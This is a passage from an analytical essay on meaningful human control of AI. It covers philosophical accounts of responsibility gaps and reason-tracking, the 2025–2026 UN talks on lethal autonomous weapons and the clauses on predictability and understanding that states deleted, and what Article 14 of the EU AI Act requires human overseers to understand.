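Tracing is meant to prevent a *responsibility gap*, in which an autonomous system causes harm and nobody can fairly answer for it. Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible as long as the machine works as its manual describes. If the brakes fail, they excuse him because he did not have enough control over what the machine did. A learning machine may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and Matthias argued that neither is then responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

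In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion, that armies should not use autonomous weapons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) summarises his argument that the principles of just war require someone who can justly answer for the deaths that occur, and that none of the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself can.

Veluwenkamp lists several philosophers who deny that these gaps exist and others who doubt that they are a problem in themselves. The coin toss suggests one reason for denying them. Someone who releases a weapon knowing that she cannot predict its behavior has made a decision about risk and can be held responsible for it, so unpredictability alone is a poor excuse.

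Ignorance is a better excuse for people who had good grounds to trust the machine. Kozlovski discusses a thought experiment about Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects an applicant called April because a program recommends it. The program is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert justifiably believes it has no such bias. It seems wrong to blame him for discrimination he could not see. Kozlovski calls people *answerable* if they can explain or justify what happened, and Herbert is not answerable either, because he cannot tell April why the program marked her down.

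Even if nobody is to blame, somebody may still owe April something. For self-driving cars, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argued in 2015 that drivers are responsible collectively, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, hold that a person who delegates work to an AI agent must answer for its conduct regardless of fault, because she could have taken precautions beforehand. They also prefer to frame the problem as a "control gap", which people close by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, rather than as a search for someone to blame.

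Strict answerability gives April a person to complain to, but it does not enable Herbert to explain anything. It is also fair only to the extent that Herbert had a real opportunity to take precautions. He has something to answer for if he could have run old applications through the program and compared the results by ethnicity, but he is hardly better placed than April if the vendor did not allow such tests. Tracing would have helped earlier, because it requires somebody to understand the program's limits and accept responsibility for them before a company adopts it.

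### Whose reasons the system must follow

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) examine this question in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* through a fatal 2016 crash, in which a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. In one sense the car tracked the driver's reasons perfectly, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car could not respond to that reason by slowing down and pulling over, because it detected neither the lorry nor the fact that he was not ready to take over.

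Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale. *Proximal* reasons, such as an intention to steer right, are simple and close to the action. *Distal* reasons, such as a plan to get home or a society's traffic law, are more general and further from it. As an illustration, they propose that a car should follow a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy insists on driving herself through fog, and her car swerves round a wreck she has not seen. John, behind her, wants to drive past the accident, but his car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to help.

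Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control if it makes the system more responsive to human reasons. That is plausible for Lucy, whose own plan was to get home alive. John's car, however, is controlled by the legislators who wrote the duty to rescue, against John's interests. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons should take priority.

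Veluwenkamp asks which kind of reason a system should track. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. This belief, with her wish to stay dry, is her *motivating* reason. If it is not going to rain, she has no *normative* reason to take the umbrella, meaning that no fact counts in favour of taking it. According to theories of guidance control, a drug addict does not control her behaviour, because she cannot act on the good reasons to stop, although she has a powerful motive to continue. Veluwenkamp infers that tracking must concern normative reasons too. This would change the verdict on the war criminal, whose weapon responds to her motives but not to the strong reasons against the attack.

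The change can make it harder to identify who is responsible. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons. On this view, a weapon that tracks the reason to minimise casualties tracks a reason that the commander shares with the programmer and everybody else, so tracking cannot show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone settle responsibility. Tracking would still determine how the system should behave, but finding someone to answer for it would depend entirely on the comprehension requirement.

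Baum and colleagues reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her correspondence. She has a duty to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, so an agent that tracks this duty tracks her reasons, even if the duty ultimately rests on reasons that everyone shares. They concede that this works only where somebody has such a role. In the case of a weapon, the commander, the programmer and the minister who bought it all do, and roles alone do not show how to divide responsibility among them.

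Kozlovski adds that reasons often don't settle a choice. A person deciding between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good. If a program picks law for her, the choice doesn't go against her reasons, but she isn't the one who made it.

### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can aim for:

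- The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car makers already define the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive, and this extends the idea to situations in which a system morally ought to operate.
- The people and the AI agents have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, so that they do not work from conflicting pictures of the situation.
- A person's responsibility is in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.
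- Explicit links connect what the AI agents do to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

One of their examples is a hiring program that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. Its makers trained it on interviews with the employer's current staff and their performance ratings. The employer sets the pass mark and gets no explanation of the scores, but hopes the program will make the company more diverse. That hope fits badly with a program trained to pick out people like the existing staff, so the second property is missing. The third is also doubtful, because the employer has full authority over the pass mark, but moving it does not change how the program ranks people.

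The second and fourth properties relate most directly to what people know or are aware of, which is hard to measure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires on drivers' experience of control with measurements of their behaviour in partly automated cars. Using both makes sense because a driver who badly overestimates what her car can do may feel completely in control of it.

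### When a system tracks better and nobody understands it

A more capable system can take more facts and reasons into account, so it may track human reasons better. But it can also do more things in more situations, which makes its effects harder for anyone to anticipate, so tracing may get worse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system that no person understands and endorses is not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it may be.

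They compare such a system to the behaviour of a manipulated or brainwashed person, which responds to someone else's reasons rather than his own. The comparison does not fit a system that tracks reasons perfectly, because that system would serve the people whose reasons it tracked, while a manipulated person serves the manipulator.

The verdict therefore needs other support, because it can count against the safer system. Suppose the hospital has to choose between two dosing programs. The older one follows a rule that any nurse can state, and it harms one patient in 500. The newer one harms one in 10,000, but nobody can say which patients are at risk or why. Among 50,000 patients, the older program harms 100 and the newer one 5. If the older program is reliable enough to count as tracking, and if tracing requires someone to know when a system fails, only the older one is under meaningful human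 control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also treat such control as necessary for a system to be morally good. It is hard to accept that the newer program would then not be morally good, since it harms 95 fewer patients.

A defender of requiring understanding could answer that the figure of one in 10,000 describes past patients. If the program has been relying on an incidental feature, like the snow in the earlier example, it may fail badly once the hospital admits different patients, and people who do not understand the program will not anticipate this. This is a good reason to want understanding, but only as evidence that the system tracks human reasons, and the reason weakens as testing improves.

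Somebody must still take responsibility however good the testing is, but a senior doctor could do that for the newer program too. She knows that it harms one patient in 10,000 and that nobody can tell when, and she chooses it anyway and will answer for the result. On a very lenient reading of "understand", she meets the tracing condition. She knows enough to approve the program's introduction but not to oversee it effectively, because she does not know which doses to check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that there are people who can actively prevent bad outcomes, and almost all she can do is switch the program off for everyone.

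Mecacci and Santoni de Sio soften the original theory by treating tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to different degrees. The hospital could then accept weaker tracing in return for much better tracking, but they do not say how large a gain in one would make up for a given loss in the other.

Baum and colleagues give the person more to do. Before the agent starts, she sets out its purposes and limits, the considerations it must respect, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises these instructions. In their example, the research leader's agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on her students, who tend to ask at short notice. She can discover this without knowing how the agent works, as long as she looks at the whole week and remembers what she owes her students. A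 more capable agent might make fewer such mistakes, but the rest could be harder for her to recognise.

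## What states agreed, and struck out, in the weapons talks

States broadly agreed on human control but found specific clauses hard to settle. Between 2024 and 2026 the GGE negotiated a *rolling text*, a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as delegations commented. The text included several rules on what people must be able to understand or foresee. The final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, keeps one of these rules in a weaker form and omits the two most demanding.

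### The draft of December 2025

In the GGE on LAWS version dated 18 December 2025, "It is prohibited" marks a ban, "must" a duty, and "should" only a recommendation. Only one of the bans depends on foresight. It forbids states to use autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The clause therefore requires effect understanding for a particular place and time, but it does not specify who must anticipate the effects.

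Nearly everything else about understanding is a recommendation:

- States *should* ensure that the weapon's "capabilities and limitations" (a phrase with a near twin in the EU's AI Act) and its anticipated effects "are understood". The means are testing, including realistic simulations, and training for operators and the chain of command.
- They *should* provide interfaces and instructions that personnel can understand.
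- They *should* ensure that those responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- They *should* ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, including by learning during the mission.

The last two work differently from training, because they leave the commander less to foresee.

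The drafters used "must" mainly where they thought they were restating existing law, for example that states must ensure individual accountability. The list that includes understanding opens with "in addition to their legal obligations", so they did not regard it as existing law. In one sentence that covers both kinds of provision, designers and users "must" take all the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account. A government could apparently comply by considering a training course and deciding against it.

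### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

The next versions, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, dates to 5 June and 7 July, brought back four terms from earlier rounds. Under these versions, states should ensure that the weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In August, just before the final week of talks, the Chair suggested making the clause stricter by dropping the qualifier "adequately" and extending predictability from the weapon's operation to its effects.

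Pakistan gave the clearest explanation of why there are four terms rather than one. Its argument appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial transcripts made by speech-recognition software. Another paragraph of the draft required people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would be lawful. They can do that only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability), and their judgement is useful only if the weapon then consistently behaves that way (reliability). Later paragraphs required individual accountability and investigations. An investigator needs records (traceability) and an explanation of what happened (explainability), so in Pakistan's account explainability mainly serves the investigator. Pakistan called the four terms a "load-bearing connection" between human judgement and accountability.

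Several delegations objected that nobody knew what the words meant. Russia did not see how anyone would apply them, but offered to work on definitions. India could accept "predictable" and "reliable" with some rewording, but not "explainable" and "traceable", which are not terms of IHL and gave weapon designers no clear instructions. Israel's position was similar. China wanted to delete "predictable" as well, arguing that international rules should not interfere too much in domestic affairs.

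A delegate from the University of Nottingham answered the complaint the next day with definitions, which the United Nations transcript records:

- *Traceability* means recording, keeping and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- *Reliability* is the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the anticipated effects.
- *Predictability* means reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use.
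- *Explainability* means understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions.

The definitions of traceability and reliability are usable because an inspector can check whether a weapon keeps a log, and testers can estimate how often it works. The definition of explainability mostly replaces one unclear word with another, since it doesn't specify who has to understand the weapon or how well. It also doesn't mention reasons, so an operator who knew how often a classifier mistakes lorries for tanks might satisfy it without knowing why the mistakes happen.

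The United Kingdom, which also wanted to keep explainability, used the words differently. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, it took "traceable" to cover reconstructing the data and "decision logic" behind an output, and proposed keeping only "explainable" because it considered the two terms so close in meaning. It also specified that the people deciding on the system's development and use are the ones who need the explanation. The Russian and Indian complaint has some merit, since two speakers who favoured the term disagreed about what it covers. But that was a reason to write a definition, which Russia had said it was willing to do.

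Turkey argued more narrowly that, without "adequately", the clause could amount to a guarantee, and that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems. Pakistan agreed that absolute predictability was unattainable and said it wasn't asking for it, but replied that a system still had to be predictable. The two positions are compatible, and a qualifier would have satisfied both. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted one, and Israel itself proposed "sufficiently predictable and reliable". Norway thought a qualifier unnecessary but could consider it. A weaker version of the clause therefore had support on both sides of the debate.

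The term "explainability" was harder to keep. Italy defended it as a way to prevent mistakes as well as to investigate them, arguing that people who develop and use a system can find and correct its biases if they understand how it reaches an outcome. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, gives an example: a program trained to recognise fighters with rifles may have learned to recognise people holding something long and thin, and so attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. Testers will find this fault only if they think to test it with such objects, whereas an explanation that highlights the long thin object might reveal it at once. This is a good argument for giving engineers explanations before a weapon enters service, but a weaker one for requiring that commanders have them, because a commander can't retrain the program in the field.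 France, which also supported the term, conceded that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary.

The United States objected to the four words, and its delegate also said that "there should not be an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because IHL contains no such norm. This is largely right as a statement of law, since attackers need to understand the weapon only as far as their legal judgements depend on it. But the Pentagon's own directive already requires training in what a system's autonomy can and cannot do, so the American objection is more about what a text may present as a norm than about what armies should teach.

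Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested avoiding the dispute by spreading the substance of the four ideas through the text instead of listing the labels in one clause. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate already covered predictability, and the paragraph requiring people to understand the weapon's expected use and effects covered explainability. Only traceability was not properly covered, and a sentence telling states to keep operational logs could fix that. This was sensible drafting, but the content would survive the loss of the four-word clause only if the other paragraphs stayed as they were.

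### The ban on effects that nobody can foresee

Israel wanted to delete "anticipated" from the ban and keep only "limited", as in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I. It argued that IHL requires an attacker to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm using the information available, but does not separately require the weapon's effects to be foreseeable. It added that unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States said it could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting, but it opposed the paragraph because it found the wording unclear and because another paragraph already restricted autonomous weapons to uses that comply with IHL.

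These objections conflict, because a ban that only repeated existing law could not also introduce a new legal standard. Austria thought the ban was existing law, and found the sudden concern hard to understand because the paragraph had been in the text for a long time without any delegation questioning it.

Israel is right about the wording of Article 51, but its fear that the ban would require certainty seems exaggerated. The draft asked for anticipation only "as required by IHL", and Israel accepts that IHL requires a reasonable estimate. A commander also probably could not know he had limited a weapon's effects if he had no idea what they would be.

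A better criticism is that the clause leaves unclear what counts as anticipating. In the earlier example, the commander who sends a munition over a busy road for six hours may know that it has a 55 per cent chance of striking at least one civilian lorry. In one sense he has anticipated the effects precisely, but he cannot tell which lorry it will hit or whether it will be empty. To make the ban stop such flights, a drafter would have to add that knowing the odds is not enough, or set a maximum acceptable risk.

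### What "can be understood" requires

On the morning of 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft. According to Chile, it dropped "explainable" but kept the other three terms. The draft also changed the paragraph on understanding. Under the December text, states were to ensure that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood"; the new draft changed this to "can be understood". According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, the Chair called this a small amendment, made because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". The United States had proposed the wording "can be understood" the day before.

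The amendment matters. Suppose an army buys a loitering munition with full test results and a clear manual, but nobody in the unit that launches it has read either. The unit fails the December standard but meets the new one, because people could understand the weapon if they tried. A comprehension requirement concerns what someone actually understands, whereas "can be understood" describes the weapon and its documents. The philosophers' tracing condition has the same weakness where it accepts somebody who is "in the position to understand". The Chair had a point, since no ministry can guarantee what a soldier understands, but a ministry can test the soldier before handing over the weapon.

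States struck out more text in the last two days. Hankyoreh 21 compared the June text with the final report and found that none of the four terms remained in the report. The report also omitted the ban on unforeseeable effects.

| Clause | December 2025 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Prohibited | Deleted |
| Understanding of the weapon and its effects | Should ensure that these "are understood" | Use and anticipated effects "can be understood" |
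| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Absent (restored in June 2026) | Deleted |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Should | Deleted |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Should | Deleted, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
| Legal review of weapons that a state modifies | Should | Deleted |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Shall refrain | Deleted |
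| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |

A statement that Turkey read out hours before the adoption partly supports this comparison and partly contradicts it. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the number Turkey cites for the paragraph on legal reviews is one lower than the day before, which is consistent with the ban having been removed from above it. But Turkey also comments on a paragraph about mission parameters. Either that clause was removed in the final hours, or it survived in a form so weak that the magazine counted it as lost.

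The week after the adoption, the Chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting, whose transcript appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a broad range of risk-reduction measures, all "underpinned by a requirement" that the weapons' use and anticipated effects can be understood. The paragraph on understanding has only modest force, though his wording alone might suggest that understanding had become the foundation of the text. Norway had said that the paragraph was expressly non-binding, and Turkey did not include it when listing paragraphs containing "must", although Turkey added that its list was incomplete.

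Utrecht's plan for saving the substance had therefore mostly failed. States had removed the ban meant to ensure predictability, and the paragraph on explainability no longer required human understanding. Moon Ah-young of the Korean peace group Peacemomo, who followed the talks in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21 that there would be less basis for finding out what had gone wrong after an accident.

The report's characterisation of a LAWS depends on what a combination of components is "capable of", which makes it even harder to say where the weapon ends. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that, read literally, the characterisation could cover sensors and analytical programs that merely might contribute to an attack.

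### "Human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement"

The December text required "human judgement and control", and delegations fought over the order of the last three words as hard as over any deletion. According to Hankyoreh 21, Pakistan had explained the two nouns in 2025. Pakistan said *judgement* covers distinction, proportionality and precautions, and *control* is the power to carry out those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target.

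Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep the phrase "human judgement and control" because the new wording, "control and human judgement", might allow a machine to do the controlling. "Human" plausibly applies to both nouns in the old phrase but only to "judgement" in the new one. Nottingham's delegate noticed that the draft of 3 September also left "human" out of "responsible chain of command and control", though a later paragraph kept it.

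Governments on the other side wanted to avoid any suggestion that a person must supervise the weapon throughout. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of use. Israel had objected earlier in the week to a separate reference to people "in control of" the weapon, partly because it might reopen the debate about human control. Their concern is partly reasonable, because a commander who programs a munition to shut down outside a certain valley has controlled it, even if software shuts it down and nobody is watching. But the old wording did not rule out this kind of control, since control only had to be "context-appropriate".

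The adopted word order, "control and human judgement", makes less difference to what a person must know than the dispute over it suggests. Judging an attack is the task that requires understanding, and the wording still makes that judgement human. But it leaves unclear whether the person who understands the weapon must also have the power to stop it. Stop Killer Robots read the draft of 3 September generously, as still recognising that people exercise both control and judgement, but worried more that the measures for exercising control now looked optional. Sri Lanka objected to the words "as feasible" in the same part of the draft, which it thought would turn a legal duty into an operational preference.

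### The Review Conference of November 2026

Pakistan had anticipated this at the close of the March session, when, according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate recalled the night in 2023 when tired diplomats kept asking each other "Can you live with it?" and ended up deleting almost everything. The 2026 report kept more than had survived in 2023, and hardly anyone thought it worthless. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it called the result a solid basis and wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took much the same view. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that campaigners blamed the United States, Russia and their allies for trying to weaken the text.

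The main argument against a treaty is that existing law is enough. Russia told the same meeting that IHL fully applies to these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Its statements in September suggest it was also concerned that a text with undefined terms may misstate the law and mislead those who have to apply it.

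Supporters of a treaty answer that the CCW exists to add to the general law. Ireland called IHL "a floor, not a ceiling" and pointed to the convention's amended protocol on mines, which includes engineering parameters that general IHL does not clearly prescribe. The ICRC noted that the same protocol restates the general rules and then adds restrictions suited to mines and booby traps. Belgium had argued in March that commanders want weapons with "predictable and controllable effects" because they will have to answer for what goes wrong.

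The mines protocol is a good precedent for using the CCW to go beyond existing law. It is a weaker precedent for including the word "explainable", because an inspector can measure a mine against an engineering parameter, but nobody in Geneva had agreed on a test for explainability. Supporters might do better with rules that an inspector can check, such as Utrecht's operational logs or the struck-out limit on the number of engagements.

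The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. As Jurist reported, a bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference decides by consensus, so this was not enough. It remains open whether the instrument the GGE is to elaborate in 2027 and 2028 will be binding. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it.

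The September report does not bind the drafters, so any delegation can again propose the clause on explainability or the ban on unforeseeable effects. Adopting either clause will require the consent of the governments that opposed them in September.

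## What the EU AI Act requires an overseer to understand

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be provided to the deployer so that its overseers "are enabled" to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. Two years after the EU passed the Act, the GGE settled for similar wording about weapons whose use and effects "can be understood". Unlike the GGE's report, the Act is binding, but Article 14 does not apply yet. Its duties fall on the organisations that build and use the system, and it does not oblige the overseer herself to understand anything.

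### When the duties begin

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment programs. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

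The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks amended passages and shows none in that article. But the Omnibus added a paragraph, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for some products where product-safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this covers. Someone who oversees AI in a medical device may then have to look to medical device law for part of what Article 14 would have provided.

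### From "fully" to "properly"

The Commission's April 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, describe how later versions softened this requirement. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked only for a sufficient understanding of what was relevant, and the final text reads "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Citing the legal scholar Lena Enqvist, they explain that fully understanding a partly autonomous system is hardly feasible, if at all.

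The change was right because nobody, including the people who built it, fully understands the limits of a program that has learned from a million CVs. The original wording would have either banned such programs or gone unenforced.

The Act does not define "properly", but the same clause also requires that the overseer be able to "duly monitor" the system and to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Proper understanding is presumably whatever lets her do this. If so, a recruiter who knows which CVs the program misreads may understand it properly even if she can't explain how its makers trained it. Being able to explain the training may not be enough for an engineer who has never hired anyone.

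The word "relevant" means that the overseer need not understand limitations that cannot matter in her job, such as poor handling of Finnish at a firm that receives applications only in Spanish. In practice, the provider is the first to decide what is relevant, when it writes the instructions with a typical customer in mind. If the provider leaves out the poor handling of Finnish and the firm later opens an office in Helsinki, that limitation may become the most important one.

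"Enabled" weakens the requirement more than either of these words do. It has the same weakness as "can be understood" in the GGE's report, since a provider can comply even if the overseer never reads the instructions.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies every requirement in paragraph 4, and paragraph 3 makes oversight depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Griesel and Matschak note that the Act explains none of these terms. They expect the demands to be generally high because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, but they doubt that such flexible rules suit those systems.

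The drafting history gives a reason to read paragraph 4's qualifier narrowly. Parliament wanted to put proportionality into paragraph 1, but the negotiators put it into later paragraphs instead. Paragraph 1 therefore still requires, without qualification, that people can "effectively" oversee the system. On this reading, a provider may adjust how much an overseer can understand, as long as oversight remains effective. A court could disagree, because paragraph 4 sets out how to implement paragraph 1, so its qualifier might apply to paragraph 1 too.

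### The five abilities in paragraph 4

| Point | What the provider must enable the overseer to do | What she needs to understand |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and notice when something is wrong | The system |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Her own tendency to rely on the system |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The output |
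| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | When an output is likely to be wrong |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | What will happen when it stops |

Point (b) requires overseers to be aware of a "possible tendency" toward automation bias, but it doesn't require them to be free of it. A recruiter who can define automation bias and still accepts every ranking could satisfy it. Experiments are needed to show whether awareness reduces bias. Parliament wanted to require providers to make overseers specifically aware of automation and confirmation bias. According to Griesel and Matschak, the negotiators dropped this requirement and put a modified version into the general duty of AI literacy.

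In point (d), disregarding, overriding and reversing an output are most naturally read as different acts. A recruiter disregards a ranking by reading the CVs in her own order, overrides it by moving an applicant from the rejected pile to the shortlist, and reverses it by calling back an applicant after the program has sent a refusal. Only reversal helps once the program has acted, and it works only if she learns of the mistake before someone else gets the job. She must have these options "in any particular situation", so a program that accepts corrections only with a manager's password would probably fail this requirement.

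The stop button in point (e) must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Griesel and Matschak give the example of a program monitoring a patient's vital signs during an operation, where simply switching it off could be fatal. Parliament also wanted an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk, but the negotiators left it out. Griesel and Matschak find this omission hard to understand.

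An anaesthetist using such a program has to know whether the button silences one alarm or shuts down the whole monitor. Knowing this is effect understanding, which paragraph 4 does not otherwise mention. If a recruitment program also bars rejected applicants from applying again for a year, paragraph 4 does not clearly entitle the recruiter to know that, unless the bar counts as one of the system's limitations.

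Paragraph 5, the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, is stricter in one respect than paragraph 4, which concerns what people are able to do. Paragraph 5 requires both people to have checked the match "separately". They need "competence, training and authority", but the paragraph doesn't specify what they should know about the system.

Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a photograph of someone it has banned, and each of two stewards would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm a false match only one time in a hundred. But if the visitor closely resembles the banned person, the resemblance may fool both stewards, in which case the second check adds little. Requiring them to check "separately" stops one steward from copying the other, but does not stop both from making the same mistake.

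### Whether paragraph 4 requires reasons

Paragraph 4 does not mention the system's reasons. The most likely basis for reading them into it is point (c), which refers to "interpretation tools and methods", because one way to interpret a score is to ask what produced it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, part of the Act's preamble, deployers should also be able to understand how the system works. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes further in its guide to Article 14, holding that the system must be designed so that people can interpret its "reasoning mechanisms".

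The binding text gives this reading little support. Point (c) mentions only "available" tools, and only as an example. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to describe a system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". This suggests lawmakers expected some high-risk systems to have no such ability. A recruiter can also interpret a score of 62 correctly without knowing what caused it, if she knows that four in ten past applicants with that score did well at interview.

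Paragraph 4 therefore requires system understanding and output understanding, but not reason understanding as a general rule. It could still require reasons where the output is misleading without them. If the program gives 62 both to mediocre applicants and to excellent ones whose CVs it could not read properly, the recruiter cannot interpret the number until she knows which kind of applicant she has. (The right to an explanation in Article 86 belongs to the person affected by a decision, not to the overseer.)

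It is also unclear how good the tools must be. Griesel and Matschak find it hard to imagine that lawmakers wanted to accept outdated tools, but concede that the wording might cover them if they still lead to correct interpretations.

### What provider and deployer owe

The provider has to design the system for oversight and write the instructions. Under Article 13, these must be comprehensible to deployers and must include:

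- the intended purpose and the expected level of accuracy, with the measures used and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- how well it performs for particular groups of people, "when appropriate";
- where applicable, what deployers need to interpret the output;
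- the oversight measures themselves.

Recital 72 adds that examples of limitations and ruled-out uses should be included where appropriate. According to Griesel and Matschak, the provider must give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, but apparently does not have to investigate them. They consider this duty easy to satisfy, which worries them because a deployer can hardly make up for oversight measures that the provider chose badly.

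Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This partly makes up for the weak word "enabled", since someone who has never learned what the system gets wrong hardly has the necessary competence. But the deployer's duty concerns whom it appoints and how it equips them. The negotiators did not accept Parliament's proposal to oblige deployers to implement oversight in accordance with Article 14 itself. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies asked for proof of oversight tend to produce an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

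Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems and already applies. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since July 2026 they have only had to "support the development" of literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The lawmakers explained in the Omnibus that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the result an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model. An employer can presumably meet it by providing a decent course, even if some staff learn nothing from it.

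This matters less for high-risk systems in the long run, because Article 26 will require competent overseers anyway. But until December 2027, Article 4 is the only one of these provisions that applies. Under the AI Act, a recruiter who oversees a ranking program today can expect her employer to support her learning about AI, but she cannot yet insist on instructions that list the program's limitations.

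### A recruitment program, from instructions to overseer

Suppose a software firm sells a program that scores applicants on their CVs, and a supermarket chain uses it to fill office jobs. A vacancy attracts 1,000 applicants, and the recruiter who oversees the program has time to read 100 CVs herself. The firm's tests show that the program wrongly rejects about 50 applicants in every 1,000. Thirty of these are among the 100 applicants who have taken a career break of more than a year, and the other 20 are spread over the remaining 900.

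If the recruiter knows only the overall error rate, she has to pick 100 CVs at random, and they will contain about 5 of the wrongly rejected applicants. If she knows about the limitation with career breaks, she can read the 100 CVs that have them and find up to 30. A good test of how a provider describes a limitation is whether the overseer can use the description to decide which cases to check.

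| Statement in the instructions | Does it serve the recruiter? |
|---|---|
| "Results may be inaccurate in some cases." | No. It is true of every program |
| "The program wrongly rejects 5 per cent of applicants." | Only a little. She learns how many errors to expect but not where |
| "Sparse encoding of non-contiguous employment intervals degrades ranking quality." | No. It describes the right weakness in terms she cannot use |
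| "The program scores people with career breaks of over a year too low. In tests it wrongly rejected 30 in 100 of them, against 2 in 100 of other applicants. Read these CVs yourself." | Yes |
| "We have not tested the program for warehouse or driving jobs. Do not use it for them." | Yes. She knows when to leave it switched off |

The firm should then build a warning about the limitation into the screen, for instance by flagging every CV with a long break, and instruct the chain to have a person read those CVs. The chain has to give the recruiter enough time to read them and the authority to put a rejected applicant on the shortlist.

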